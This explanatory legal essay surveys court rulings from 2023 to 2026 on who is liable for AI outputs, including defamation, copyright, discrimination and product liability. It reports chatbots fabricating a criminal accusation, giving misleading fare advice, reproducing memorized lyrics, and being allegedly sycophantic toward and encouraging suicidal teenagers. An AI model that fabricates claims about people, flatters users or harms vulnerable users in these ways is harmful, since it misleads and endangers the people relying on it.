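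These figures are weak evidence of how many businesses rely on the provision. Most responses came from the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. The 41% is hard to reconcile with the 78%. Perhaps some respondents feared that removal would end copyright in work they had made with AI's help, which it would not. The most common written comment on that question was that removal would cause confusion and reform might be better. But AI companies hardly defended the protection. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs.

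In its report of 18 March 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found "minimal evidence" that anyone uses the protection in section 9(3) or that it has much economic effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Britain has no copyright register and a business can rely on the protection for years without any public record. Still, those who value the protection could have described how they use it in two consultations.

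The government concluded that the protection for computer-generated works should be removed unless evidence of its value appears, and that it would keep monitoring how the protection is used in the meantime. It gave no date for legislation. It also left open how much a person must contribute before a work counts as AI-assisted, a category that would keep full copyright. Removal would make this threshold more important, because a picture below it would have no copyright instead of 50 years of protection.

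Removing section 9(3) would not end disputes over who made the arrangements, because the same question also determines who owns the rights in films and sound recordings. If the subscriber had asked for a ten-second video of the flower show, the same four candidates could still argue over it. Design law has a similar rule for computer-generated designs, which the UK Government did not propose to change in the 2024 consultation.

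Section 9(3) still appears to be in force. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture, media and sport committee, told the minister for creative industries that it was unclear which minister now led on AI and copyright. She asked about progress on digital replicas, labelling and licensing, among other things, but none of her six questions was about computer-generated works.

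## 2023 to 2026: who answers for what a trained model says, decides or copies

If a flower-show poster has no author, the main consequence is that anyone may copy it. But a false accusation or an unlawful copy harms someone, who then has a reason to sue. Since 2023 courts have considered such claims against businesses that deploy automated systems, vendors that supply them and developers that train them. The defendants often argued that someone else was responsible for the output, usually the user and in one case the chatbot itself.

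### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Its answer suggested that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Moffatt booked and applied, but the airline refused because it did not allow retroactive applications. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had given "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the bereavement travel page. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the regular and bereavement fares.

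The claim, for negligent misrepresentation, went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

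The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because Air Canada would have been vicariously liable. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement.

Apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who designed it (Lenczner Slaght, 2024). In November 2022, it could well have been a programmed system that returned stored answers. The tribunal didn't need to know this to decide the case, so its reasoning applies equally to a learned system. Sookman describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

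The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*. It awarded Moffatt $812.02 in total. A deployer might have escaped liability for carelessness by showing how it tested the chatbot and how rarely the chatbot gave wrong answers. The decision does not bind other courts, and it gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough.

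### A hiring tool as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells employers human resources software, including tools that screen job applicants. He alleges that these tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that they discriminate by race, age and disability. The claim was difficult because American employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs.

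Mobley's lawyers tried two ways around this. They argued that Workday was an "employment agency", which the federal court in northern California rejected because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for its customers. They also argued that Workday was the employers' agent, since the federal statutes count an employer's agents as employers. On 12 July 2024 the court found this plausible. The employers had allegedly handed over to Workday a traditional part of their own work, rejecting some candidates and advancing others, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. A company that only sold a spreadsheet for sorting applications would not have taken over that work.

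The possible agent here is Workday, a company that can be sued, not its software. The court did refuse to distinguish between human and software decision-makers, saying that doing so would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). That warning may be a little strong, because each employer could still be liable for its own hiring. But an applicant rejected 100 times by different companies may not know which of them used which tool, and no single employer can see the pattern, while the vendor is in a much better position to see it.

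Mobley's claim also suits a learned system because he relies on disparate impact, a form of discrimination that depends on unequal results rather than intent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. Black applicants then advance at two-thirds the rate of white applicants, below the four-fifths that US federal guidelines use as a rule of thumb. The employer may still be able to show that the selection method is necessary for the job, but the applicant doesn't have to find a line of code that mentions race, which may not exist. A model trained on past hiring decisions could, for example, mark down gaps in employment and so reject people who had been ill. Freeman Mathis & Gary report that the court has let disability claims based on such indirect signals proceed.

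The case has grown since 2024, but no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary certification to a collective action, which lets other applicants join the age claim (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). A further order followed on 6 March 2026, but Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought it had changed very little. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed part of the latest complaint but let claims under California's discrimination statute continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs had shown enough connection to the state by alleging that Workday designs and runs the tools from there. At this stage the judge assumes the allegations are true, but the plaintiffs still have to prove them, including how far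 employers left the decisions to Workday.

### A false accusation that nobody wrote

On 3 May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a lawsuit in which the foundation's founder was suing the radio host Mark Walters for embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer. According to *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), Walters had never been treasurer and the lawsuit did not exist, although ChatGPT produced the full text of a complaint. People in the field call such fabrications hallucinations. Riehl found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, for defamation.

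A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains the court's reasons in detail. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to state "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and knew that the lawsuit he was asking about was more recent than the model's training data. This reasoning depends heavily on who the reader was. A landlord who had never used a chatbot and asked about Walters as a possible tenant might well have believed the answer.

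But such a landlord would also have seen the warnings, and it is unclear how much those would count on their own. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true. Goldman points out that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have little future. That result seems too generous to developers, because people use these systems to get information and the warning is the same whether or not the answer is reliable.

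Walters also failed to prove fault. An American public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court counted Walters as a public figure, partly because his programme reached 1.2 million people. He reasonably objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT's output, but the court said he would have lost even under the ordinary negligence standard. He had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not try to rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading".

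His main negligence argument was that OpenAI had released a system it knew would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence.

Damages were the weakest part of Walters's case. He admitted he had lost nothing. He could not get punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, and the court could not presume damages without actual malice because it considered the subject a matter of public concern. Goldman thinks the claim was too weak to teach much about stronger ones.

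The Walters case shows why a test of knowledge is hard to apply to a trained model. When a reporter writes that someone is an embezzler, a court can ask what the reporter believed, but no OpenAI employee chose the sentence about Walters or had even seen it. The developer will nearly always win if a court requires a person who knew that this sentence was false, and nearly always lose if it is enough that the developer knew its model produced some falsehoods. Walters quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". But a newspaper editor also knows that next year's paper will contain mistakes, and that doesn't make the editor reckless about each one.

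It would make more sense to ask what the developer knew about a particular kind of output. Suppose a model falsely accuses someone of a crime in 1 in 10,000 of all its answers, but in 1 in 5 when a user asks about a lawsuit filed after the training data ended (both figures are invented). A developer that knew the second figure and did nothing could be called reckless about those answers, even if it had never heard of Walters. Like the Singapore Court of Appeal's test in the B2C2 case, this approach could reward a developer for not measuring the error rate. Negligence law deals with that problem better, because a court can ask whether a careful developer would have measured it.

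Knowledge is easier to prove after a complaint. If Walters had written to OpenAI and the same accusation had kept appearing, somebody there would have known that it was false. The complaint would not have proved that anyone knew this at the time of the first publication. A developer also can't just delete the sentence, because the model may produce the accusation again in different words.

### Song lyrics and the argument that users make the copies

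Knowledge is less of an issue in copyright law, because someone who copies a protected work can infringe without knowing it. Disputes are more often about who did the copying. In Munich, GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

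OpenAI replied that its users were responsible, since the outputs came from their prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected this argument. According to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and architecture and operated the system, while a user's prompt merely set the process off. HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* adds that the judges thought the model and its parameters largely controlled the output.

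The judges granted an injunction and ordered OpenAI to disclose information and pay damages, with the amount still to be determined. They accepted that removing lyrics from a trained model may be technically difficult, but did not think this excused OpenAI from preventing further copying. They rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the judgment was not final.

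This case was easier to decide because one company group had done everything. When one firm trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells access, the court's reasons apply to different firms. The first may have chosen the data, while only the third can filter what customers receive.

An adviser to the EU's highest court has since proposed a more conditional rule in *Like Company v Google*. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles Google's chatbot, Gemini, allegedly reproduced between June 2023 and May 2024. Gemini can fetch web pages to answer a user's question, so a copied passage may come from one of those pages rather than from the model's weights. According to IP Stars, the Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the provider makes a reproduction when a user's instruction matches or refers to an article and the answer displays it.

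On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that a chatbot's answers can sometimes infringe a press publisher's rights. The publisher has no monopoly on the facts. Infringement depends on whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the article, and whether the chatbot obtained the text unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

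Under Szpunar's test, a service that returns a whole lyric on a simple request would probably still be liable, but a provider with a good filter might not be if one determined user got around it. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. According to Sookman, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that claims over infringing outputs could go forward in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. That ruling concerned only whether the claims were legally tenable.

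The argument about users also came up in London, where the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty said Stability had copied about 12 million of Getty's pictures to train the model. According to DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025), Stability answered that the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom and that users were responsible for any infringement in the outputs. Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, so Mrs Justice Joanna Smith did not decide who had made the outputs for the purposes of copyright.

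On 4 November 2025 she held Stability liable for infringing Getty's trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had occasionally generated pictures with Getty's watermark on them. Briffa's *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI* describes the infringement as historic and limited. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, takes the ruling to mean that a model provider can't shift this liability to its users. That is sensible for watermarks, since most users presumably did not want them and they appeared because Stability had trained the model on pictures that carried them.

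### Whether a trained model contains a copy

The Munich and London courts also considered whether the model is itself an unlawful copy, regardless of what it outputs. The answer matters because a developer can add a filter to stop a model from outputting a lyric, but the filter wouldn't change the weights.

In Munich the judges held that memorized lyrics are reproduced twice, in the model and again when the user receives them, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. They thought the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a lyric has 300 tokens, and the software picks each one at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 every time, the chance of getting the whole lyric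 is

0.9³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 53 trillion

The model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.999 to produce the text in about three attempts out of four. General knowledge of German would not produce probabilities that high. Training must have adjusted the weights to fit that particular text, even though no engineer could identify which weights store it.

Getty's argument in London relied on a provision about imported goods, section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Under that provision, an article is an "infringing copy" if someone imports it and making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty said that making the weights in Britain would have been an infringement because training involves copying pictures, and that it didn't have to show that the weights contained any of them. Stability replied that an infringing copy must at least be a copy.

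Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but agreed with Stability on the main point, that the weights were not an infringing copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence, the weights had never stored Getty's pictures. The passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* makes clear that a model does not become an infringing copy just because someone made copies while making it. Similarly, if a student unlawfully photocopies a textbook and then writes notes in their own words, the photocopy is an infringing copy but the notes are not.

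The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Munich judges had evidence of lyrics reproduced almost word for word, while Smith found that the weights contained no copies. Both findings could be true of the same model. If a 4-gigabyte model was trained on 2 billion pictures (invented figures), it has an average of 2 bytes per picture, too little to store them all, but it could still have memorized a few that appeared thousands of times in the data. An English judge with evidence like GEMA's might therefore find a copy in the weights, and the Munich court might find no copy of an obscure photograph.

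The German and European views of training are harder to reconcile. EU law lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The Munich court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to training itself. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the EU court not to answer the Hungarian questions about training, which Szpunar considers hypothetical, but adds that the exception generally covers it. He calls some of his views on these matters provisional. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* had already found parts of the Munich reasoning helpful and others unconvincing, and thought the EU court might eventually settle the matter.

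In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She thought the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally, according to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty's case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

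Even a win for Getty might have a limited effect. Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that weights enter the United Kingdom only when someone downloads the model there. When a British customer uses the model through a website, the weights stay on a foreign server, so a developer could perhaps avoid liability by withdrawing the download.

### Too remote to be the author, close enough to be liable

Under the American authorship rule, a user who types a short prompt has too little control over the resulting picture to be its author. A Munich court found OpenAI sufficiently involved in producing a lyric to be liable for it, although nobody at the company had asked for the lyric or chosen its words. The two positions may seem inconsistent, since the first treats the machine's output as nobody's work and the second treats it as the developer's act.

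These are different questions, however. An author has to contribute original expression, but copying requires no originality. A shop that photocopies a novel for sale is liable for the copies but is not their author. The lyrics in the Munich case already had authors, whom GEMA represented, and nobody had to decide whether ChatGPT's output had a new one. Similarly, a newspaper can be liable for printing a defamatory letter that a reader wrote.

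The two results rest on a similar view of how the systems work. The US Copyright Office thinks a prompt leaves most of the picture to the model, and the Munich judges thought the model largely controlled the text. If that is right, the user is not the author of what the model adds and isn't the obvious person to blame when the model adds someone else's lyric. It would be contradictory to decide, on the same facts, that a user controlled the words for liability but not for authorship.

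A user could also be liable if they supplied the copied words, for example by pasting a lyric into the prompt and asking for it back, or if they sought them out by trying 40 prompts to get around a filter. Anyone who prints the result on a T-shirt could be liable too. Jason Allen's claim to his prize-winning picture carries a similar risk. If a court accepted that his 624 prompts controlled what the picture shows, and one of the figures turned out to be copied from an illustrator, it would be hard for him to argue that Midjourney was responsible for that figure.

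British law comes closer to a real inconsistency, because one party could own the copyright in a poster while another is liable for copying in it, although neither drew it. Under section 9(3), the subscriber who typed seven words about a flower show may own the copyright in the poster because they made the arrangements for it. If the tulips are copied from a botanical drawing, a court that followed the Munich reasoning would hold the developer responsible for the copying.

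There is still a reasonable case for dividing responsibility this way. The subscriber cannot know that the tulips resemble one of a billion training pictures, whereas the developer chose the pictures and can test for copying. The developer also benefits from selling subscriptions at £10 a month, so Marino and Tamburrini's maxim, that whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens, does not clearly count against the division, even though the subscriber gets the poster. The developer can also spread the cost of an occasional claim over all its customers.

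## 2023 to 2026: American product liability reaches trained behaviour

American product liability law has long included the idea that a business should pay for the injuries its goods cause and spread the cost over its customers. The rules are mostly state law. Many states follow section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 402A makes the seller of a defective product strictly liable. Since 2024 families have relied on such rules to sue chatbot developers, and in 2025 a Florida jury applied them to a driver-assistance system. To decide these cases, courts must determine what counts as a defect when a product's behaviour comes from training.

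### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so it affects every unit in the product line. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger they could have avoided if they had known.

The misplaced decimal point in the pharmacy's programmed table is hard to classify. Every copy of the software contains it, which suggests a design defect, but nobody intended it, which suggests a manufacturing defect. A wrong dose from the learned assistant would more clearly be a design defect, because every copy has the same weights and the developer never specified a dose for any particular question, so the error doesn't depart from any written specification. A file corrupted while downloading would have a manufacturing defect, but such cases must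 be rare. In the Tesla case described below, the plaintiffs' manufacturing claim failed because they had no evidence of a departure from the intended design, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by a defence law firm.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, objects to how the Institute's later Third Restatement handles malfunctions. The Third Restatement treats them, like manufacturing defects, as departures from what the manufacturer intended, and so discards an older test based on what consumers expect. Geistfeld, who leads the Institute's project on civil liability for AI, would restore the original meaning of section 402A, and argues that tort law could then encourage AI safety measures instead of penalizing them.

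Warnings are a limited remedy. A notice that the assistant errs more often with infants would help a parent, but a general notice that AI can make mistakes would not. Under Florida law, people who never read a warning generally can't claim that it was inadequate, unless its inadequacy kept them from reading it.

Most claims about trained behaviour therefore concern design. Florida lets a plaintiff use either of two tests, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out in the Tesla case. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product, used as intended or in another foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

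### What a different design would be

An alternative design for a machine tool might add a metal guard, which an engineer can fit and test. Someone injured by a learned system can propose several kinds of alternative design, but some are much easier to prove than others.

The developer could have used different training data. If the dosage model errs mostly with infants, the patient's lawyer might propose adding 50,000 checked infant doses. To find out whether this worked, the patient's expert would have to retrain the model, probably with the developer's data and computers. The retrained model might also do worse with adults. The emergent misalignment experiments showed that new data can affect behaviour unrelated to its subject.

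The developer could have used a different objective, such as one that scored a tenfold overdose as a far worse error than a slightly low dose. This is equally hard to prove unless the developer has already tried it, as sometimes happens. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A plaintiff who can point to a safer earlier version doesn't have to speculate about whether one was possible.

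More testing matters because the results might have led the developer to change or withdraw the model. It is not an alternative design in itself, since testing does not change a model's weights.

A filter is the easiest alternative design to prove. A short program could compare each dose with the published maximum for the drug and block anything higher. An expert could run it over last year's 2 million logged answers and count the wrong doses it would have caught and the correct ones it would have blocked. The best evidence that a learned system is defective may therefore be a simple programmed filter that the developer left out.

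### A safeguard for $300,000 a year

Suppose that such a safeguard costs $300,000 a year and cuts the assistant's wrong doses from 100 to 20. Most wrong doses do no damage, because they are only slightly off or because somebody notices. If 5% of them injure a patient, at an average cost of $150,000 per injury (all these figures are invented), then

wrong doses averted = 100 − 20 = 80

injuries averted = 80 × 0.05 = 4

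harm averted = 4 × $150,000 = $600,000

The safeguard prevents harm worth twice its cost, so the design without it looks defective. Nobody has to explain why the model gave any of the wrong doses to reach that conclusion.

The safeguard's cost should include the correct answers it blocks. If it blocks 1 in 1,000 of them, about 2,000 customers a year will have to call a doctor instead. At $100 a call, the total cost rises to $500,000, and the safeguard is still worth having. At $200 a call, the total is $700,000, and the developer has a good argument for leaving it out.

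The result also depends on the error rate. Leaving aside the blocked answers, a safeguard that removes four-fifths of the errors averts 0.8 × 0.05 × $150,000 = $6,000 of harm for each wrong dose the model would otherwise give. It pays for itself at 50 wrong doses a year, or 1 in 40,000 answers. Buiten (2023), in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, argues that courts will have to set an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems. This calculation gives one, but only for this safeguard at this price, since a cheaper filter would lower the acceptable rate.

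A developer that reasonably expected 10 wrong doses a year could defend leaving the safeguard out, because it would avert only $60,000 of expected harm. If the developer thought 10 and 100 equally likely, the expected harm averted would be $330,000, slightly more than the safeguard costs. Uncertainty about the rate therefore does not in itself excuse leaving the safeguard out.

If nobody could have estimated the error rate when the developer released the assistant, neither side can complete the risk-benefit calculation, and the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. In Florida the patient has that burden and would probably lose on this test. Florida also judges a design by the scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) applies this rule to both design tests. In California, once the injured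 person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so the lack of an estimate would count against the developer. The patient could also try the consumer-expectations test, because people may expect a safe dose whether or not anyone knows how often the assistant gets it wrong.

Testing could have put an upper limit on the dosage assistant's error rate. By the same arithmetic as before, 120,000 test questions without an error would have shown with about 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 40,000. Checking the answers at a dollar each would have cost less than half as much as one year of the safeguard. A general chatbot is much harder to test this way, because people can ask it anything and some harms may develop only over months of conversation.

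### A jury divides the blame for a Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. He was relying on Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

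The plaintiffs' design case was mostly about the limits Tesla had put on Autopilot. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, objected that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was unsuited for. According to the owner's manual, the computer-vision system would recognize only barriers on or near freeways and highways, because those were the ones Tesla labelled. The alleged gap was in the training data, but the proposed remedy was to prevent drivers from using Autopilot where the data was inadequate. General Motors already restricted its own system this way. Cummings also said that Tesla should have monitored drivers' faces instead of sensing pressure on the steering wheel, which McGee had been touching while he looked for his phone.

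Another argument concerned the trained behaviour more directly. Video from the car showed that it had detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a minivan, but it neither warned McGee nor braked. Cummings could not say how Tesla should have designed the system to make better decisions, and the plaintiffs called the relationship between Autopilot and the emergency braking "opaque". Tesla argued that this made Cummings's opinion unreliable. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed in June 2025, ruling that an expert may testify that a product failed to meet consumers' expectations without explaining its inner workings. Tesla had helped create those expectations with a commercial stating that "The car is driving itself". The ruling means that the manufacturer of a learned system cannot defeat every design claim on the ground that nobody can explain how the system works.

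In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had admitted he was responsible for driving safely, but Bloom had ruled before the trial that an accident can have more than one legal cause. The Florida jury could divide the blame between driver and manufacturer, whereas prosecutors had charged only the person behind the wheel after the Uber crash in Tempe.

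Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In its brief supporting Tesla, the Chamber argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that McGee overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, and that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car brake for nonexistent threats and cause other collisions. The last point is a fair objection to one of the alternative designs, but it is much weaker against limiting where Autopilot works, which a competitor already did and federal safety investigators had recommended to Tesla in 2017.

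### Whether a chatbot is a product

No one disputed that a Tesla is a product, but the developer of the chatbot app Character.AI argued that its app was not. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

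In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, before she had to prove any of her allegations. The company called its app, Character.AI, a service. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and people who blamed a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* for a death have lost for this reason. But another Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a claim that its design distracted a driver. The federal court therefore held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

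Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms such as "Uhm". The court counted these as design choices. Berbari and Laws conclude that the ruling limits liability to the app's functional design and excludes what the chatbot writes. This distinction works well for an age check, but a mannerism such as "Uhm" is part of the text the chatbot produces. In a learned system, design and content are hard to separate because the same training determines both. It might work better to treat a general tendency, such as posing as human, as design and a single sentence as content.

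Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims. The court accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output was speech. It relied on Justice Barrett's opinion in a social media case. Barrett had reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts with a certain message carries out a person's expressive choice, but she was less sure that anyone makes such a choice when a company leaves the decision to a large language model. The Florida court thought Character.AI was closer to the second situation.

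On this reasoning, the fact that nobody wrote the chatbot's words weakens the developer's free-speech defence, which would have been much stronger if a screenwriter had scripted them. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the court's analysis "cursory", and the analysis does have a gap. The court began with the rights of listeners, who may value a text regardless of who or what produced it, but then asked whether anybody had chosen to express something. It also excluded "expressions" from product liability without deciding whether a chatbot's output is expressive, though there is less reason to exclude output that isn't.

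The negligence claim survived too, because Garcia alleged that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so neither a jury nor an appeals court will decide these questions in this case.

### Raine and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first case of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his "suicide coach". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their strict-liability claim relies on what an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies liability and argues, among other things, that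 Adam broke its terms of use.

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case with 11 others on 3 February so that one judge could manage them together, although the Raines had objected. The families who asked for this blame similar design choices in each case, including a memory that stores intimate details, constant availability, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to agree with users and affirm their feelings. Engineers build a memory feature much as they would in any program, and a jury can easily imagine ChatGPT without it. But sycophancy comes from training, so the families will probably need OpenAI's records or its other models to show that a less sycophantic version was feasible.

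*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and four individuals filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, which could make it liable under consumer-protection law even if ChatGPT has no defect. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers another recent suit, over an alleged plan for a wife to murder her husband.

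One case closely resembles the pharmacy example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. A filter that compares each dose with a published maximum would not have helped, because the alleged danger was taking too little. Her parents might instead propose that ChatGPT refuse to write such schedules, but OpenAI could reply that this would deprive other patients of useful information.

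No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT's design is defective.

### The defence that California took away

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred the defence that the AI acted on its own. The statute applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, which covers the learned dosage assistant but probably not the programmed table.

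In California, the developer and the pharmacy therefore could not argue that the model's independent behaviour broke the causal chain between their conduct and the injury. But the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect. AB 316 expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer could argue that the safeguard would not have caught this dose, that nobody could have expected such an injury, or that the pharmacist ignored an obvious mistake.

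Foreseeability is likely to be the most important of these. OpenAI is already making a similar argument in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a federal case in California about a murder and suicide, the judge noted that a duty to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. Under AB 316, a developer that cannot blame the AI may still argue that it did not expect the AI's behaviour, but it has to support that argument with evidence about what it knew and tested.

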